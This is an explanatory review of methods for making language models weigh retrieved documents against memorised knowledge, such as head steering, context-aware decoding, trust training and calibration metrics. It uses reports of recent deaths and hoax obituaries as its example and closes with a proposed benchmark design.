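A saved record or a better prompt changes the text a model receives. Developers can also change how the model uses that text to produce an answer, by adjusting its calculations while it runs or by training it differently. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on invented facts. Many of the methods reduce one kind of error but increase the other, because a model that is more likely to accept a real obituary also tends to be more likely to accept a fake one.

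### Recalled and copied answers inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the model's working representation of the current one. Suppose the context is "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". One head may copy "London" from the first sentence, while another may bring up "Warsaw" from what the model learned about Poland in training. Later layers combine these contributions, and the model uses the last layer's output to score every possible next token.

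In their test of 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues also converted each layer's output directly into scores, as if it came from the last layer. The scores for the memorised answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, so a developer who wants to change which answer the model gives has many layers in which to do it.

Earlier researchers had divided the influential heads into "context heads", which promote the document's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the answer learned in training, and had tried switching off one group. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the heads do not divide this way. The study tested small open models on six kinds of facts, including capitals, book authors and company founders, in a collection now known as ParaConflict. Each false claim appeared both as a single sentence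 and as a fluent paragraph.

In a small version of Google's Gemma, two of the four context heads with the most influence when the document was a single sentence had the opposite effect when it was a paragraph. Switching off one of them moved the probability of the document's answer by 13 percentage points with a sentence and by 17 points in the opposite direction with a paragraph. A developer who adjusted that head to make the model accept one-line news alerts might make it reject full obituaries.

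Adjusting more heads did not always help. With a false paragraph in the context, Gemma gave the correct, memorised answer a probability of 3%. Adjusting the most useful head raised this to 12%, and adjusting the top three raised it to 24%, but adjusting the top ten raised it to only 14%. Later heads take their input from earlier ones, so a change to an early head can alter what a later head does.

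Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to get around this. It uses four example facts to find a few heads whose adjustment never hurts in any kind of conflict. The model processes the question once, and the software saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, the software adds or subtracts a scaled copy of the saved outputs, which the other adjustments have not disturbed. The table shows how often Gemma gave the correct answer from memory, averaged over the six kinds of facts.

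| Method | No false claim | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Prompt to answer from memory | 78% | 30% | 11% |
| Adjusting heads in a single run | 77% | 59% | 53% |
| JuICE | 79% | 75% | 73% |

JuICE can also make a model more likely to follow the document. On five sets of questions that called for following the context, it raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 43% to 67%.

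These are large gains, but someone has to choose the direction before the model answers, and JuICE does not measure whether a particular report deserves belief. It would make a model deny nearly every death after its cutoff if set towards memory, and repeat more hoaxes if set towards the document.

### Detecting which source a model is using

If software could detect that a model is about to ignore an obituary it has just retrieved, it could run another search. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tried to detect a similar failure in computer code. Removing a function from a programming language after a model's training cutoff creates much the same problem as a death, because the training text was correct when people wrote it.

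The researchers told three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that a Python function or operator they had used no longer existed. The models mostly kept using it. They also tended to keep their old answers in a plain question-answering test. When a prompt announced that another city had just become a country's capital, the largest model still gave the old capital 96% of the time.

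Bae and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether its answer came from memory or from the prompt. It worked well on the kind of task it was trained on. When they trained it on questions and tested it on code, its accuracy was mostly close to 50%, the level of guessing. It reached 81% in a few layers of the largest model, but this overstates its usual accuracy on code because it is the best result across many layers and three models.

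Steering was even less effective. The researchers tried to make a model switch sources by shifting its activations in the direction the classifier had found. For the largest model, this worked in 12.6% of the coding cases with a classifier trained on questions, and in 2% of the cases about capitals.

A detector for deaths would probably need examples of deaths to learn from. Even a perfect detector would show only which source the model was following, not whether that source was right.

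### Giving the document more weight

A simpler method leaves the inside of the model alone and adjusts the scores at the end. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call it context-aware decoding. The software runs the model twice, with the document and without it, and combines the two scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the document − *a* × score without it

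The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *a* = 0 leaves the model as it was. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Suppose a user asks whether a former minister is alive or dead, an obituary is in the context, and *a* is 0.5.

| | Score for "alive" | Score for "dead" | Probability of "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the obituary | 4.0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| With the obituary | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
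| Adjusted | 1.0 | 2.25 | 78% |

The adjusted score is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0 for "alive" and 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 for "dead". The adjustment therefore changes the answer the model gives after reading the obituary from "alive" to "dead".

A hoax page that produced the same scores would also raise the probability of "dead" from 38% to 78%, because the formula includes nothing about the page except its effect on the model.

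The obituary raised the model's odds of "dead" from *e*⁻⁴ to *e*⁻⁰·⁵, a factor of about 33. By Bayes' rule, the model in effect gave the obituary a likelihood ratio of 33. The adjustment raises that ratio to the power 1 + *a*, which here makes it about 190. No single value of *a* suits both of the earlier examples, in which an agency report deserved a ratio of 10,000 and an anonymous post a ratio of 3. Turning 33 into 10,000 requires *a* to be 1.6, while turning it into 3 requires *a* to be −0.7, which weakens the document's effect.

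The adjustment also doesn't change the model's initial estimate of the chance that the person has died. According to the life table, a man of 84 had a 9.7% chance of dying in the 14 months after the model's cutoff, but the model in this example started at 1.8%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped one name for another. With *a* = 1, the share of questions on which LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Those answers were all false, so the same increase would count as a failure in a test of whether models resist hoaxes.

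The method may help more with the details of a true report. One of the paper's examples is a death notice for an Irish actor named Lally. The ordinary summary gave his first name as Pat and his age as 82, neither of which was in the notice. The adjusted summary included only what the notice contained.

### Letting the weight vary

Later methods set the weight separately for each token. In Wang, Prasad and colleagues' *AdaCAD* (2024), *a* measures how much the probabilities with the document differ from those without it, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. *CoCoA* (2025) blends the two sets of scores, using a weight that also depends on how certain the model is with and without the document.

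AdaCAD helps mainly by avoiding errors that a fixed weight introduces. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with reliable documents, Llama 3 8B scored 85.7% with ordinary decoding, 40.2% with *a* fixed at 1 and 82.5% with AdaCAD. But on the passages with swapped names, the fixed weight scored 77.9% and AdaCAD 62.3%. Averaged over all the models and question sets, AdaCAD was 14.2 points better than the fixed weight and 2.4 points better than ordinary decoding.

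In the obituary example, AdaCAD would set *a* at 0.17 and raise the probability of "dead" to 53%. It gives a report more weight the more the report conflicts with the model's memory, so a shocking hoax can get as much weight as a shocking true report.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, argue that methods of this kind fail with false documents because they can only move the model's answer towards the document. Their alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move it either way. ARR gives the document extra weight if it makes the model more confident in its top answer, and moves the answer back towards the model's memory if the model was more confident without the document.

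To test it, they built a benchmark that first checks which facts each model learned in training. Each model answers every question in three wordings without a document, and the benchmark keeps only the facts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
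| Ordinary decoding | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Fixed weight (*a* = 1) | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

Some of the low scores reflect badly formed answers more than misplaced trust. The test required an exact match, and pushing models strongly towards the document made some write too much and others stop early, answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark", for example. ARR was the only method that made much difference with false documents, but the four main models still answered only 16–33% of those questions correctly with it.

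ARR would probably do badly with deaths. In the obituary example, the model assigns "alive" a probability of 98% without the obituary and 62% with it. ARR would therefore shift the answer towards what the model learned in training, lowering the probability of "dead" from 38% to 25%. The model tends to assign "alive" a higher probability for better-known people, so ARR could reject the deaths that are easiest to confirm.

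Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ARR does not assess how reliable a source is or whether several sources agree. All these decoding methods also need the model's scores, which many commercial services do not provide. OpenAI or Anthropic could build such a method into a chatbot, but a company that only receives text from their models could not.

### Training a model when to trust a document

Training can in principle teach a model to assess the document itself. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed for "situated faithfulness", the ability to answer correctly both when the document is right and when it is wrong. They tested each question once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one, then averaged the two accuracies.

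Their method trains the model on pairs of its own explanations. If the model's answer is wrong, the researchers give it a correct document and ask it to explain why the document is right. They then tell it, falsely, that the document is wrong and collect a second explanation. They train the model to favour the first explanation. When the model's answer is right and the document is wrong, they reverse the procedure.

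Llama 3 8B averaged 51.0% with a plain prompt and 53.5% when it reasoned about both answers without training. Training raised that to 62.4%. The fairest comparison is with the best method that needed no training, a rule that kept the model's own answer whenever its confidence was high enough. That rule scored 58.7%, 3.7 points below the trained model.

The results were worse on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. It is the set in the study most similar to questions about recent deaths.

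| Method | Right document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| Warning that the document may be wrong | 89.3% | 11.0% |
| Rule based on the model's own confidence | 69.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained reasoning | 70.0% | 29.3% |

Training made the model much better at rejecting wrong documents but much worse at accepting right ones. If all errors are equally bad, the trained model beats the plain prompt only when more than 44% of the documents are wrong. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 death reports were false, and a false announcement did 20 times as much harm as a false denial. If the FreshQA rates applied there, and every wrong answer to a true report were a denial, the plain prompt would cause 474 units of harm, the trained model 577, and the simple warning, which is easy to add, 461.

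Huang and colleagues' method teaches a model to check a document against its memory, but this check can't distinguish a real death after the training cutoff from a hoax. Training a model to handle reports of deaths would have to reward it for checking the outlet, the date, the person's age and whether anyone else has reported the news.

### Learning from a Bayesian model's guesses

Another approach trains a model on the judgements of a program that follows Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller. The traveller has hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the model learns which flight the traveller chose.

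There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can keep a probability for each set and update it after every choice. After five rounds, this program picked the right flight 81% of the time, while random guessing would score 33%. The table shows how three small models compared before and after training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
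|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The untrained models barely improved after the first round. Models trained to imitate the program's guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds, did better than models trained to imitate a perfect assistant. This is probably because the program's guesses change only as the evidence does, while the perfect assistant's first recommendations rely on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet and so teach a model little about how to use evidence.

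The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products online, which is encouraging. But those tasks also involve working out what somebody wants, and none of them requires a model to decide whether to believe a source or to give up something it learned from thousands of documents.

Developers could adapt the method to deaths. A training example might give a person's age, the time since the cutoff and the kind of report, with a target probability calculated using Bayes' rule. After a single agency report, the target would be 99.9% for the man of 84 and 95.6% for the man of 31. The hard part is choosing the likelihood ratios, because nobody has measured how often each kind of outlet reports a false death. In the flight task, the researchers could calculate these ratios exactly because they wrote the rules of the simulated world. With deaths, a model would learn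 any mistake in the estimated ratios along with the method.

### Why newer training data is not enough

Frequent retraining shortens the gap between a model's training cutoff and the present but can't close it. Claude Fable 5.1 came out about two months after its cutoff, and by then a man who had turned 84 at the cutoff had a 1.4% chance of having died. People probably ask about a death most in the first few days after it, before any new model could have been trained on it. A new model may also miss deaths that happened shortly before its cutoff.

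Knowledge editing changes selected parameters so that a model gives a different answer about one fact, without full retraining. To keep up with deaths, a provider would first have to confirm each one. If users might ask about 10,000 of the people who die each year, the provider would need to make about 27 edits a day. Each edit should also change the answers to related questions, such as who now chairs the person's company and whether their spouse is widowed. Li and colleagues found that one component can play several roles, so these edits may disturb other answers too.

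A mistaken edit to the model, like a mistake in a list of deaths, would affect everyone who asked about that person, and they would have no link to check. An obituary in the context can also change the model's answer, and the software can remove the obituary as soon as a correction appears.

### Measuring whether a model updates as it should

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model handles evidence well, because a model can reach the right answer by giving in or by trusting everything. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property described earlier into a measurement. For many questions, they recorded a model's belief before and after it reasoned or debated, and fitted a straight line:

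change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. A slope of 0.1 means a claim starting at 80% gains six points more than one starting at 20%. On average, such a model's reasoning strengthens the view it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If the model updated rationally, its starting belief would not predict the change, and the slope would be zero.

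They tested the score on forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. Entrenchment was common across models and instructions, and forecasting was among the worst areas. Where the right answers were known, higher scores went with lower accuracy. A second model, such as GPT-4o, estimated each belief from the first model's text, so the score measures how confident the first model sounds. That is reasonable for a chatbot, since its users see the same text.

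The slope misses two failures that matter for reports of deaths. It is zero if a model ignores every obituary, and also if all its estimates rise by ten points after a search. Comparing the model's final beliefs with the facts would reveal the first failure, and the average change in its estimates would reveal the second.

Researchers must include the many searches that find no death as well as those that find one. If they include only searches that find a death, a rational model will almost always become more confident that the person has died.

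Other tests compare a model's answers with one another. Changing the order of the evidence shouldn't change the final belief when the order carries no information, but the review *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass this kind of test. Gupta, Corona and colleagues report a more positive result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed models flips of a biased coin and found that the models broadly followed Bayes' rule, with most of the error coming from poor starting beliefs. With a news report, unlike a coin flip, a model also has to judge how strong the evidence is.

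Researchers could also check whether a model gives the same kind of report equal weight for different people. Suppose the model starts from the life-table figures, then reads a similar agency report about each man and becomes 95% sure that each is dead. Dividing the odds of death after the report by the odds before it gives a likelihood ratio of about 180 for the 84-year-old and about 8,600 for the 31-year-old. Unless the two reports differ in some other way, the model has treated the same evidence as nearly 50 times stronger in one case. It has probably assigned a fixed confidence to any death an agency reports, without taking the prior into account.

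### A fair test for deaths

No one has tested any of these methods on real deaths. The test described earlier, which uses real and fabricated obituaries, needs several changes to be fair. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it should include only people who died in August 2025 or later, because the model's training data may include reports of some deaths from between February and July.

Researchers would match each person who died with a living person of the same sex, age and occupation whose Wikipedia page had a similar readership before the cutoff. As Jiang and colleagues did, they should first ask the model about each person in several wordings, and keep only pairs in which it correctly identifies both people. Otherwise, if the model accepts a report because it learned little about the person in training, they could mistake that for a tendency to rely on the document.

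The reports shown to the model need the most care. A careful reader would believe a flawless imitation of a Reuters report that a living person had died, so it would be wrong to call the model gullible for believing it. Each hoax should therefore contain something the model could check. Some of the true reports should look weak, so that the model can't succeed by rejecting everything from small outlets.

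| Evidence | Person | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| No report and no search | Dead or alive | The model's information may be out of date |
| An anonymous post | Dead or alive | One unconfirmed post reports the death |
| Reports by two agencies that checked separately | Dead | The person has died, with the date and sources |
| One notice in a genuine local paper | Dead and little known | The paper reports the death, and no second source has turned up |
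| An imitation news site that gives the wrong age | Alive and famous | The report is probably false, with the reasons |
| Ten copies of one false story | Alive | The copies all trace back to one unreliable source |
| A report, then a correction after an interview | Alive | The first report was wrong |

A private search engine with a fixed set of pages, including old profiles, would give every model the same material and keep the hoaxes off the public web. The pages and the system prompt should agree on the date, since Gemini treated an unexpected date as a sign that the news was invented.

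Each case should last several turns. Jeripity Venkata found that models are less likely to accept a contradicting statement once they have given their own answer, so in some conversations the model would answer from memory before it saw any report. The simulated user would then object without evidence in half of the conversations and supply a real correction in the others. A reliable model would change its answer only when the user supplied a real correction.

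The main results would be how often the model denies a real death and how often it announces a false one. These rates should be reported separately, because a combined score would hide the trade-off seen in the decoding and training results. The researchers should also record how often the model fails to confirm a death that two agencies have reported, because a model that always hedges would avoid both errors without being useful.

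To measure calibration, researchers could ask the model for the probability that the person has died, using a separate copy of each conversation so that the request doesn't affect the answer. They could then compute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for dead, 0 for alive). This would penalise both overconfidence and needless doubt.

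The matched design requires a correction because half the people in the test are dead, but only 9.7% of men who turned 84 at a model's cutoff would have died within 14 months. If a model gave these men a 9.7% chance of being dead before searching, its estimate would look far too low. For that group, each dead man should count only 0.107 times as much as each living one. The researchers would also have to match the mix of reports to what a search really finds, and that mix is harder to estimate.

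Researchers should compare every method with simple alternatives, including a model that accepts every report and a short program that combines a life table with a fixed likelihood ratio for each type of source. If an elaborate training method can't outperform that program, developers could use the program instead.

With 500 matched pairs, a true error rate of 2% would usually produce a measured rate between 1% and 3%. That is precise enough to expose a serious fault but not to rank two good models. The researchers would also need new names for each new model, because deaths that occur after one model's cutoff soon appear in another's training data.
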